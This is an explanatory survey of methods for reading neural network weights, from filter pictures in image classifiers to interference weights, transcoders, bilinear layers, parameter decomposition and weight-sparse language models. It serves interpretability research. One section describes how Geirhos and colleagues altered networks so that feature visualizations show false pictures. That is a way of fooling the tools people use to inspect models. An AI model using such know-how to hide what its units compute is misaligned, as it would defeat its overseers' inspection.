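Krizhevsky introduces filter pictures simply as an intuitive way to interpret weights. The documented link to the 1980s is Hinton himself, who wrote the 2012 paper on deep image classification with Krizhevsky and Sutskever. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) describes filter pictures as a typical way to compare first layers. Among the papers it cites for this are two by Hinton from 2006. Hinton's group clearly helped to keep the practice going, but these citations don't go back as far as the displays of 1984 to 1986.

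The 2012 network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same filter at many positions in the image, as the T and C network had done on a small scale. It competed on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where an answer counts as wrong if the correct class isn't among the network's top five guesses. Its error rate was 16.4 percent, compared with 26.1 percent for the runner-up. Each first-layer filter covered 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it had only 363 weights, and a small picture could show them all. Many of the filters looked like stripes at various angles and widths, and others looked like blobs of colour.

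### A repair guided by pictures

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used such pictures while training a similar network and saw that a few first-layer filters had grown much stronger than the rest. They fixed this by shrinking any filter whose root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1 back to that limit.

They also rebuilt the 2012 network and found that its first-layer filters picked up very fine and very coarse detail but little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, in which fine patterns appear as coarse ones. They traced the aliasing to the stride of four, meaning that the filter moved four pixels from one position to the next.

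Stripes that repeat every 5 pixels show how this happens. A filter that moves 4 pixels at a time advances by four fifths of a cycle with each step, so its responses repeat every five steps, or 20 pixels, exactly as they would for stripes four times as wide. With a stride of 2, the filter advances by only two fifths of a cycle, and its responses differ for the two patterns. In general, avoiding this confusion requires stripes that repeat over more than two strides, which means more than 8 pixels for a stride of 4 and more than 4 pixels for a stride of 2.

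Zeiler and Fergus cut the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride to 2. The new filters were more distinct, and fewer were blank. The error on the 50,000 validation images fell from 18.1 to 16.5 percent, or about 800 fewer mistakes.

It is less clear how much of this came from the repair, because the new network also had a stride of 2 in its second layer and full connections in its third to fifth layers, where the original had connected only some of the units. Zeiler and Fergus don't report a run that changed only the first layer. Another of their experiments enlarged the third to fifth layers and lowered the error by a further half point, so changes in those layers can matter. The aliasing was visible only in pictures of the second layer, which they made by a different method, and not in the weights themselves.

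### Do clean filters mean a better network?

Random filters look like television static, but they can work well. In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) kept a network's filters random and trained only a simple classifier on its outputs. It correctly classified 95.2 percent of the images in NORB, a collection of photographs of toys, compared with 94.4 percent for an earlier convolutional network with trained filters.

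Training mattered more on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes introduced in Krizhevsky's 2009 report. Saxe and colleagues got the following results using greyscale versions of the images.

| Input to the classifier | Correct |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 28.2% |
| Best network with random filters | 53.2% |
| Best network with trained filters | 59.5% |

The best trained network beat raw pixels by 31 points, and random filters beat them by 25. Training improved every design tested, but many trained networks still did worse than random ones with a different filter size, stride or pooling size.

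Pooling explains much of this. In these networks, a pooling unit sums the squares of one filter's responses at neighbouring positions. Saxe and colleagues proved that, if the filter wraps round at the edges and overall brightness isn't its strongest component, the input of a given strength that activates the unit most is a regular grating at the filter's strongest frequency. The grating's exact position doesn't matter. Without the wrapping, a grating is still close to the best input.

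A ring of four cells is enough to show this. The filter has a weight of +1 from one cell and −1 from the next, so it measures the difference between neighbours. Each input below has a strength of 2.

| Input | Responses round the ring | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the filter: 1.41, −1.41, 0, 0 | 2.83, −1.41, 0, −1.41 | 12 |
| Alternating: 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2, −2, 2, −2 | 16 |
| Uniform: 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

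The weight image is still the best input for the filter at a single position, but the pooling unit responds more strongly to the alternating pattern. A random filter contains many frequencies, and one is nearly always the strongest, so a pooling unit can detect stripes even though the filter beneath it looks like noise.

Simple methods can also produce good-looking filters. *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011) compared four ways of learning filters from small image patches. One was K-means, which groups the patches and uses each group's average as a filter. When the patches were first whitened to remove the correlations between pixels, K-means produced sharp local edges very similar to those from more complicated methods. With a very large number of filters and a stride of one pixel, it reached 79.6 percent accuracy on the colour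 version of CIFAR-10 and 97.2 percent on NORB, better than any earlier published result. Coates and colleagues found that the number of filters and the stride could matter more than the learning method.

Their experiments showed that whitening could change how filters looked without improving accuracy. It made the filters of restricted Boltzmann machines look more like local edges. With 100 filters it also made the machines more accurate, but that advantage disappeared with more filters. For K-means, however, whitening was crucial to accuracy.

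Krizhevsky found that letting a network learn how much each pixel varies, instead of fixing that value beforehand, greatly reduced the error of its reconstructed images but made its filters noisier, and more of them stayed as points. Erhan and colleagues concluded that "appearances can be deceiving" after training a three-layer network on patches of photographs. They would have dismissed it as a bad model from its first-layer filters alone, but pictures of its second and third layers showed that it had learned something interesting.

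Filter pictures are therefore more useful for finding particular faults than for ranking networks. A filter that has much larger weights than the others or stays blank is worth investigating. Noisy filters are harder to interpret, because training may have failed or not finished, or the useful structure may be in a later layer.

### Beyond the first layer

A second-layer unit receives its input from filters instead of pixels. Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 first-layer filters, so each second-layer unit has 96 small grids of weights. Each grid shows where one filter's response raises or lowers the unit's activation, but not what that filter detects.

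Krizhevsky avoided this problem by drawing each second-layer unit as a row of eight first-layer filters, the four with the strongest positive connections to it and the four with the strongest negative ones. The filters with positive connections tended to look alike. In a few rows, the unit had positive connections to edge filters at one angle and negative connections to their mirror images.

Others drew the combined picture, the weighted sum of first-layer filters that came out blank for the network with P and Q. Erhan and colleagues compared it with a method they called activation maximization, which was an early form of feature visualization. Activation maximization looks for the input x that solves

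x* = arg max h(x), subject to |x| = ρ,

where h(x) is the unit's total input and ρ is a fixed strength. A program starts from random pixels and calculates how h would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It moves all the pixels in the direction that raises h, rescales the picture to strength ρ and repeats until h stops rising.

For one linear unit, this procedure only reproduces the weight image. If h(x) = w · x + b, the direction of steepest increase is w for any picture x. Each step therefore adds a multiple of the weights, and rescaling gradually removes everything else. The calculation below uses two inputs, weights of 3 and −4, no bias, a strength of 5 and steps that add the weights once.

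| Step | Input 1 | Input 2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 4.47 | −2.24 | 22.4 |
| 2 | 3.84 | −3.20 | 24.3 |
| 3 | 3.44 | −3.63 | 24.8 |
| Limit | 3 | −4 | 25 |

The limit is the pair of weights because the chosen strength equals the length of the weight arrow. Any other strength would give a scaled copy of the weights.

For a second-layer unit with sigmoid units beneath it, the direction of steepest increase is

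v₁y₁(1 − y₁)W₁ + v₂y₂(1 − y₂)W₂ + …,

where W₁ is the weight image of the first hidden unit, y₁ is its activity and v₁ is its weight to the second-layer unit. If all the activities are near 0.5, every factor y(1 − y) is about 0.25, and the sum points the same way as the simple combined picture. But a hidden unit with an activity of 0.99 has a factor of only 0.01, so its weight image counts for much less. The balance changes as the picture changes, which the combined picture can't reproduce.

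If the network with P and Q uses sigmoid units instead of threshold units and the strength is free to vary, the output unit's total is highest when the brightnesses of the three cells add up to 1. The program starts with all three cells dark, brightens them equally, and stops when each reaches a third. The picture is no longer blank, but it doesn't show the reader that one fully lit cell would give the same total.

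Erhan and colleagues started the search from nine random pictures for each unit to see how often this kind of ambiguity arose. On handwritten digits and on patches of 12 by 12 pixels, most starts led to roughly the same picture. The pictures for some third-layer units trained on digits looked like incomplete digits, and those for some units trained on photographs showed corners. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, however, different starts no longer led to a single picture.

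Larger networks also tended to produce pictures that people couldn't recognize. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, therefore added regularization, extra rules that steer the search towards more natural images. This makes the results easier to interpret, but part of what a reader recognizes may then come from the rules rather than the unit.

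Zeiler and Fergus started from real photographs instead of synthetic images. For each unit, they took the nine photographs that activated it most and traced the activity back through the layers to the pixels responsible. For one fifth-layer unit, the photographs seemed to have little in common, but the traced pictures showed that the unit was responding to grass in the background. They checked the method on a few photographs by covering parts with a grey square. A unit's activity fell sharply when the square hid the area marked in the traced picture.

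### Labelling the weights between hidden layers

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, used feature visualization to go back to the weights. In a convolutional network, the weights between two layers form an array with four dimensions:

[horizontal position, vertical position, input channel, output channel].

A channel is the set of all units that share one filter. A layer with 3 by 3 filters, 100 input channels and 200 output channels has 180,000 weights. These form 20,000 grids of 3 by 3 weights, one for each pair of input and output channels, and each grid can be drawn like any weight image. Voss and colleagues placed a feature visualization of the input channel at one end of a grid and one of the output channel at the other, so that a reader could see what each weight connects. They compared these visualizations to variable names in a computer program.

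They applied this to curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and drew one detector's grids for several input channels side by side. A simplified arch (∩) detector with made-up weights shows how to read such a display. It has three input channels, and each channel's grid has one positive weight, one negative weight and zeros elsewhere.

| Input channel | Weight of +2 | Weight of −2 |
|---|---|---|
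| Rising lines (/) | left | right |
| Horizontal lines (—) | top | bottom |
| Falling lines (\\) | right | left |

An arch has a rising line on the left, a horizontal line at the top and a falling line on the right, so its total is 6. An upside-down arch totals −6. A straight line across the top totals only 2, because the horizontal channel has one nonzero weight there.

Without the labels, a reader would see three grids, each with one white and one black square, and have no reason to think of an arch. Wrong labels would be worse, because a reader who saw "rising" and "falling" swapped would take the same grids to mean a funnel with a lid.

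Units in deep vision networks have too many input channels to draw them all, so Voss and colleagues usually chose those with the largest weights. They admit that they don't know how much a unit's behaviour depends on the many small weights they left out. Their selection relies on the old assumption from Hinton diagrams that large squares matter most, in networks where small weights are far more numerous.

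Researchers also compressed many grids into a few using non-negative matrix factorization, which finds a small number of groups of input channels whose weights follow similar patterns. For one family of units, which detect a change from fine to coarse texture, two groups accounted for much of the connection pattern, one responding to fine texture and the other to coarse.

Sometimes the informative connection runs across two layers, and expanded weights can show it. They are the product of the weight matrices between the two layers, with any nonlinear steps left out or replaced by linear ones. In InceptionV1, one unit's strongest incoming weights come from five units that compare black and white with colour. Expanding the weights one layer further back shows that these connections together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

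Expanded weights use the same calculation as the combined picture for P and Q, so they can fail in the same way. Suppose one hidden unit computes max(0, left − right) from the amounts of fine texture on two sides, another computes max(0, right − left), and a boundary detector adds the two. If the amount is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, the total is 1. But the expanded weights from the left and the right are both 1 − 1 = 0. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in a real boundary detector, which seemed unaffected by a texture unit that strongly influenced it.

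Voss and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody before their project had turned weights between hidden layers into meaningful algorithms. They mention that earlier researchers worked out the weights of toy networks by hand, but the oldest work they cite is from 2009. Krizhevsky's rows of eight filters had already pictured what was at the other end of the connections, but did not show the weights or their positions. The 1980s panels had shown a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights together for the same purpose, but *Visualizing Weights* shows no sign of borrowing from them.

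### Can the labels be trusted?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose feature visualizations were false. In one of their designs, unit F responds to feathers, unit D responds to donuts, and a classifier E gives 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture. With a large constant k, the circuit can be written as

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

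A = B + C.

Suppose k = 100 and a photograph gives F = 8 and D = 1. Because the input is a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 8 and A responds as the feather unit would. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The program therefore draws a donut for A, even though A detects feathers in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the whole last layer of InceptionV1, and its accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. They could make the pictures show the Mona Lisa. A second method, which needed no classifier, added units that were inactive on natural images. It made the pictures of 512 units in another network look almost identical without changing that network's accuracy.

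Both methods require someone to alter the network, and Geirhos and colleagues present them mainly to show that such deception is possible. The first would be fairly easy to spot in a Hinton diagram, because the weights of size k from the classifier would be much larger than the rest. The second relies partly on a strongly negative bias, which most plain grids don't show.

Their test of an unaltered InceptionV1 is more worrying. For each layer, they compared the activity produced by a photograph of, say, a cat with the activity produced by the feature visualization of the cat output. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualizations scored roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. A picture can therefore activate the cat output strongly without activating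 the earlier layers the way photographs of cats do.

This test covered only the output units of one network, using one method. The result may not apply to curve detectors, which lie much earlier in the network, with fewer layers in which the routes could diverge. But the test gives no reason to assume that pictures of curve detectors are faithful.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the inputs giving the highest and lowest activity, together with those two values, aren't enough to predict how a unit responds to other inputs. This holds for neural networks in general, even for linear units with more than one input. Activation maximization recovers a linear unit's weights when the overall strength of the input is fixed, but their proof instead lets each pixel range from 0 to 1.

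Two linear units, one with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the other with 0.2 and 0.8, then have identical pictures. Both reach their maximum of 1 when both inputs are 1, and their minimum of 0 when both are 0. But if only the first input is on, one gives 0.8 and the other 0.2. Fixing the input's strength would make the two pictures differ. This works for linear units but not in general, because the output of a network with hidden layers can vary in almost any way away from its maximum.

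The proof uses a demanding standard, a guarantee about every possible input. A researcher may only want a first guess about how a unit responds to photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues agree that feature visualization can be useful for exploring. They advise against using it to confirm a hypothesis and recommend combining it with other evidence, such as real images that activate the unit. For the arch detector, a researcher could also draw arches at many angles and check whether the response falls as expected from the weights.

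## What can be read from the weights of a language model?

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are numbered but, unlike pixels, have no natural arrangement, so neighbouring squares in a Hinton diagram of the first weight matrix would belong to unrelated words.

Language models also have far too many weights to draw. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 67 million weights, which is tiny by present standards. About 28 million of them lie outside the tables that turn tokens into activity and back. Drawn in square cells 10 pixels wide, these would fill about 340 ultra-high-definition screens.

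Somebody who looked through all the screens would still find the weights hard to interpret because of superposition, which means that a layer stores more features than it has units. A feature is a property of the text, such as being in French. Each feature is spread over several units, and each unit takes part in several features, so one unit's row of weights mixes unrelated features. Most attempts to read these weights therefore start by changing the coordinates so that the rows and columns represent something a person can recognize.

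### Three features in two units

Suppose two units have to store three features, A, B and C. One solution gives each feature an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. The weights from the features to the units are then as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

The pattern in each row of this diagram is an accident, because rotating all three arrows by the same angle would change the squares without making the features any easier or harder to tell apart. A reader would still take unit 1 for a detector of A and unit 2 for a comparison of B with C.

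The next layer can recover a feature by taking the dot product of the units' activity with that feature's arrow. The direct weight from one feature to another is therefore the dot product of their arrows, which is 1 for a feature with itself and cos 120° = −0.5 for any two different features.

| | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| To A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| To B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| To C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

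Drawn as a Hinton diagram, this table has three white squares on the diagonal and six black squares elsewhere, each half the area of a white one. The black squares are only a side effect of fitting three arrows into a plane, though they make the features look as though they inhibit one another. The objects in Hinton and Sejnowski's 1984 network also inhibited one another, but that inhibition helped with the task.

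The black squares do harm only when features occur together, so the arrangement is good only for features that seldom do. With rectified output units, A alone gives totals of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the outputs are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. A and B together give totals of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both come out at half strength. If all three are on, their arrows cancel and every output is zero.

Five features in the same plane, 72 degrees apart, make the diagram harder to read. The dot products are 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the other pairs, so some of the unwanted squares are now white, and the black ones have 81 percent of the area of the squares on the diagonal.

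Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained networks of this kind to copy many features through a narrow layer. For inputs x and weights W, the output is

max(0, WᵀWx + b),

where WᵀW is the table of direct weights between features. Perfect copying needs only the diagonal. Olah and colleagues call the rest interference weights.

In one experiment, Olah and colleagues trained two networks from different random starts to copy 100 features squeezed into 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Retraining can therefore expose interference, just as it exposes patterns that belong to only one of many solutions. The size of a weight is a less reliable guide, because useful and interference weights overlapped in size when the task was more complicated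 than copying, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Olah and colleagues present these results as preliminary.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) give more realistic evidence of mixing. They trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 hidden units in each layer to be active at once, which made the units much easier to label. They then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 units to imitate one of these layers. They measured the links between new and original units by which ones were active together, and about 150 of the original units accounted for 80 percent of each new unit's links. One new unit combined body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time.

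The mixing also showed in the weights. For each new unit, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weights of the original units, giving more influence to those most closely linked to it. The cosine between this average and the new unit's weights was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled control. A row of weights in a crowded layer is therefore partly a blend of rows that would have been readable on their own.

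### Direct weights between distant parts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token's position, a transformer holds a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this list and adds its output back to the list. Attention layers copy information from earlier positions. MLP layers are ordinary layers of hidden units that work on one position at a time.

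Layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, so a much later layer can still use an early layer's output. If an early unit adds its activity times the vector w, and a later unit multiplies the stream by its weights r, the direct weight between them is r · w. Multiplying the two layers' weight matrices gives these direct weights, often called virtual weights, for every pair of units at once.

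In 2021, researchers at Anthropic used products of weight matrices to read small transformers that had only attention layers. For a model with one layer, these products gave tables showing which tokens tend to follow which, and which earlier tokens make a continuation more likely. The rows and columns of these tables correspond to tokens, so readers can tell what an entry connects without a picture.

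Expanded weights for vision networks had to leave out the nonlinear steps between two layers. The direct route through the residual stream has no such steps, apart from the rescaling that many models apply, but the product describes only that route. Even in a one-layer model, more attention to one token leaves less for the others, so the effect of an entry in the second table depends on what else is in the text.

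### Large weights that do no work

MLP layers need another change of coordinates because of superposition. A common choice is a transcoder, a wider replacement for the layer that is trained to give the same output with only a few of its units active. Those units usually respond to recognizable features, and the direct weights between them are easier to label.

Researchers can rarely check whether a transcoder has found the right features, but Korznikov and colleagues could, because they knew the units of their sparse model. The cosine between a unit's true outgoing weights and the closest match in the transcoder averaged 0.71, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a layer's output from that same output. A transcoder that spans several layers can also get the order of steps wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in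 a small logical network, where the transcoder turned a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps that gave the same answers.

Good features don't remove interference. Anthropic's 2025 circuit tracing work found many direct weights between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused over millions of tokens, because the two features were never active together. According to Olah and colleagues, avoiding such weights was the main reason for tracing one prompt at a time. A trace shows which connections mattered for that prompt, while a table of weights would include every connection.

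In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured the problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder and multiplied out all the direct weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This produced about 331 million weights, over a hundred times as many as in the original model.

In one example, the model had to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE with "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" favoured the output "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight could only make predictions worse. On a Hinton diagram, it would be the largest white square in its row.

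Turner and colleagues therefore gave each weight two other scores. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the model's error when they remove it. Its effectiveness estimates how much removing it changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight that adds an amount a to the score of one token with probability p, the effectiveness is the average of

½p(1 − p)a².

Suppose one weight adds 4 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.0001, and another adds 1 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.3. In a Hinton diagram, the first weight's square has four times the area of the second's. But the first weight's effectiveness score is 0.0008 and the second's is 0.105, so the second matters about 130 times as much. Effectiveness derives from the saliency measure in "Optimal Brain Damage". Sorting by it moved "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place.

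Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, but the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In some rows the large weights made sense. For instance, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to parts of Chinese characters.

Another feature was active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights came from positions in the text. Position also affected the feature through attention, and the two effects almost cancelled, so anyone who started with the large white squares for these weights would have explained the feature wrongly. The informative weights were negative ones from other kinds of white space, which kept the feature off where attention alone might have turned it on.

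Removing the least effective 70 percent of the weights raised the error by 0.01, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 1 percent. Removing 85 percent raised the error by 0.07 and still left about 50 million weights for a one-layer model. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, so Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would reduce the number much further. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong coordinates.

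### Layers that multiply

Multiplying matrices doesn't work across an ordinary hidden layer, as the network with units P and Q showed. A bilinear layer avoids this problem. Each of its hidden units computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them, with no other input-output function. Every output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, so a table with one weight for each pair of inputs describes that output completely.

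The XOR task makes a good example. With +1 for on and −1 for off, the correct output is −x₁x₂, which can also be written as

−x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ − x₂)² − ¼(x₁ + x₂)².

The right-hand side contains two patterns. One has a white and a black square, and matching it raises the output. The other has two white squares, and matching it lowers the output. These patterns are the eigenvectors of the table of pairs. For a larger table, a standard calculation finds the eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … and their strengths λ₁, λ₂, …, so that

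output = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + ….

Each e has one entry per input, so with image inputs it can again be shown as a weight image. This image is exact even though the layer isn't linear. Squaring removes the sign of the match, so a pattern and its photographic negative have the same effect.

*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) applied this to handwritten digits and found that the strongest eigenvectors were largely interpretable. Some had one orientation of a digit in their positive part and another in their negative part. The results for a small language model were preliminary. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) also found interpretable patterns in toy tasks, image classification and language modelling.

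The main drawback is that the network must have bilinear layers. An existing language model can be retrained to use them, and *Weight-based Decomposition* reports that one reached the error expected of a model of its kind. Depth is a harder problem, because the number of first-layer eigenvectors grows as the width raised to the power of the number of layers. A model with three layers and a width of 256 would have almost 17 million.

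### Splitting the matrices into pieces

Parameter decomposition works on existing models. It treats a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece computes one weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on through one set of outgoing weights. In the example below, piece 1 responds to inputs 1 and 2, and piece 2 to inputs 2 and 3.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece 1, to output 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
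| Piece 1, to output 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Piece 2, to output 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Piece 2, to output 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole matrix, to output 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Whole matrix, to output 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The Hinton diagram shows only the whole matrix, not the pieces that add up to it. Its largest square shows the sum of one weight from each piece, and its one empty cell is where two weights cancel.

The matrix can be written as a sum in endless ways, so its numbers don't determine the pieces. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) looks for a split in which only a few pieces matter for any one input. If only input 1 is on, for example, piece 2 does nothing and could be removed. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that a method from the same family, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), is more practical. It uses very simple pieces, like those in the table,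 and learns to predict which of them an input needs instead of always keeping a fixed number.

Bushnaq and colleagues made the test for whether a piece is unnecessary stricter. Two large pieces might cancel on some input, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one changes the answer. Their method counts both as necessary. During training, a program searches for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unnecessary pieces, and the decomposition must still keep the model's output the same.

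They split 24 matrices of their four-layer model into 38,912 possible pieces, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, each position in the text needed 205 of them. They measured the effect on performance by the model's loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token.

| Version of the model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
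| Original | 2.71 | 6.7% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 6.6% |
| Needless pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 5.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 5.2% |

The last row is worse than it looks because the original model had reached a loss of 2.95 after only about 11 percent of its training. Most of what it learned in the remaining 89 percent is therefore missing from the pieces that the method marks as important. A longer search for damaging combinations also broke the decomposition. The outputs differed from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure after 20 steps of search, and by 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete resistance to such a search would be desirable, but some pieces marked as unnecessary evidently still matter together.

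The pieces have fairly clear roles. For example, one responds to the word "it", and another to words such as "and", "or" and "but". The method also used about the same number of pieces when it had up to eight times as many available, whereas transcoders used almost all the extra units they got. This suggests that the number of pieces reflects something about the model.

Some pieces also revealed structure that drawing each part of a layer separately would have missed. An attention layer has several heads, each with its own weights for selecting earlier tokens. In the second layer, two pieces that spanned all the heads worked together to direct attention to the most recent tokens. Removing one of them greatly reduced that attention in several heads.

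### Training with most weights at zero

Weight decay shrank the useless weights in small networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI went further, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to exactly zero. The share they kept shrank during training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. With so few connections, it is hard for a model to spread a feature over many units.

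The models learned to write Python code, and Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 small tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, another program looked for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activity. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in equally capable ordinary models. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

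The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (units or channels) and nine connections. In the first layer, one unit is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string. A drawing of these responses in the style of a Hinton diagram would show two white squares for the first unit, and one white and one black square for the second.

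Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It measures nesting depth by averaging an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tested this on the complete model, which made the predicted mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure that nobody had tested for is better evidence for this reading of the circuit than the circuit's size.

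A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes it as a challenge to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead tried to get sparse connections from a model that was already trained. They approximate a weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each unit between A and B has only a few incoming and outgoing connections. Exact factorizations without the zeros needed more connections to do the same tasks, so the reduction came from the sparsity and not from factorization alone.

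When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of the language model GPT-2 Small with factors, the loss was 3.90. Training the factors' nonzero weights further lowered it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model trained sparsely from the start on 140 times as much text. But after this training, the factors describe a slightly different model from the original. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices.

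A small circuit can still give the wrong explanation. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments and then added a nonsense task: continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time, although there was no reason for the model to have learned this rule. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten nodes. Deleting enough of a network can apparently produce a circuit that the network never used.

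Drori also used sentences with two names, in which the final pronoun had to match the first name. During the search, the two people were always of opposite sex, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many circuits did this, and they failed almost completely when both people were of the same sex. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent in those cases, so it can't have been relying on this shortcut. Drori's main experiments set deleted units to zero instead of their average, which may have made the circuits' failures worse. Testing circuits on a kind of sentence left out of the search would expose the shortcut.

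### Asking what one square does

Like the 1980s displays, these methods examine the weights themselves, not only the units' activity. But Hinton and Sejnowski could draw the weights as training had left them, in a layout that came from the task. With a language model, researchers first have to find suitable coordinates, usually by running the model on a lot of text, and the result is more often a list of labelled connections than a picture. Products between tokens, the eigenvectors of bilinear layers and one version of Yan and colleagues' factorization are exceptions that need only the weights. That version stayed closer to the original matrix than the one fitted to text, but it predicted text less well when most of the weights were removed.

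Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, came closest to asking what a single square in a Hinton diagram does. They deleted one weight at a time and recorded where in a collection of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules describing those places. A program tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't.

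Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the rise to 0.0002, so the rule accounts for 80 percent of the effect. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply reduces the rise to 0.0009, so the rest of the text accounts for 10 percent. The rule's score is the lower of 80 percent and 100 − 10 = 90 percent, so it scores 80 percent, above the pass mark of 75. A rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because otherwise the rule "always" would pass.

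Rules for 15 percent of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models passed reliably on new text. The share was 9.6 percent in a sparse model that Drori had trained on stories, and 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary models. One weight in the story model mattered mainly around words such as "called" and "shouted". In the sparse models, rules passed for about a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on the loss. These rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it contributes at those points.
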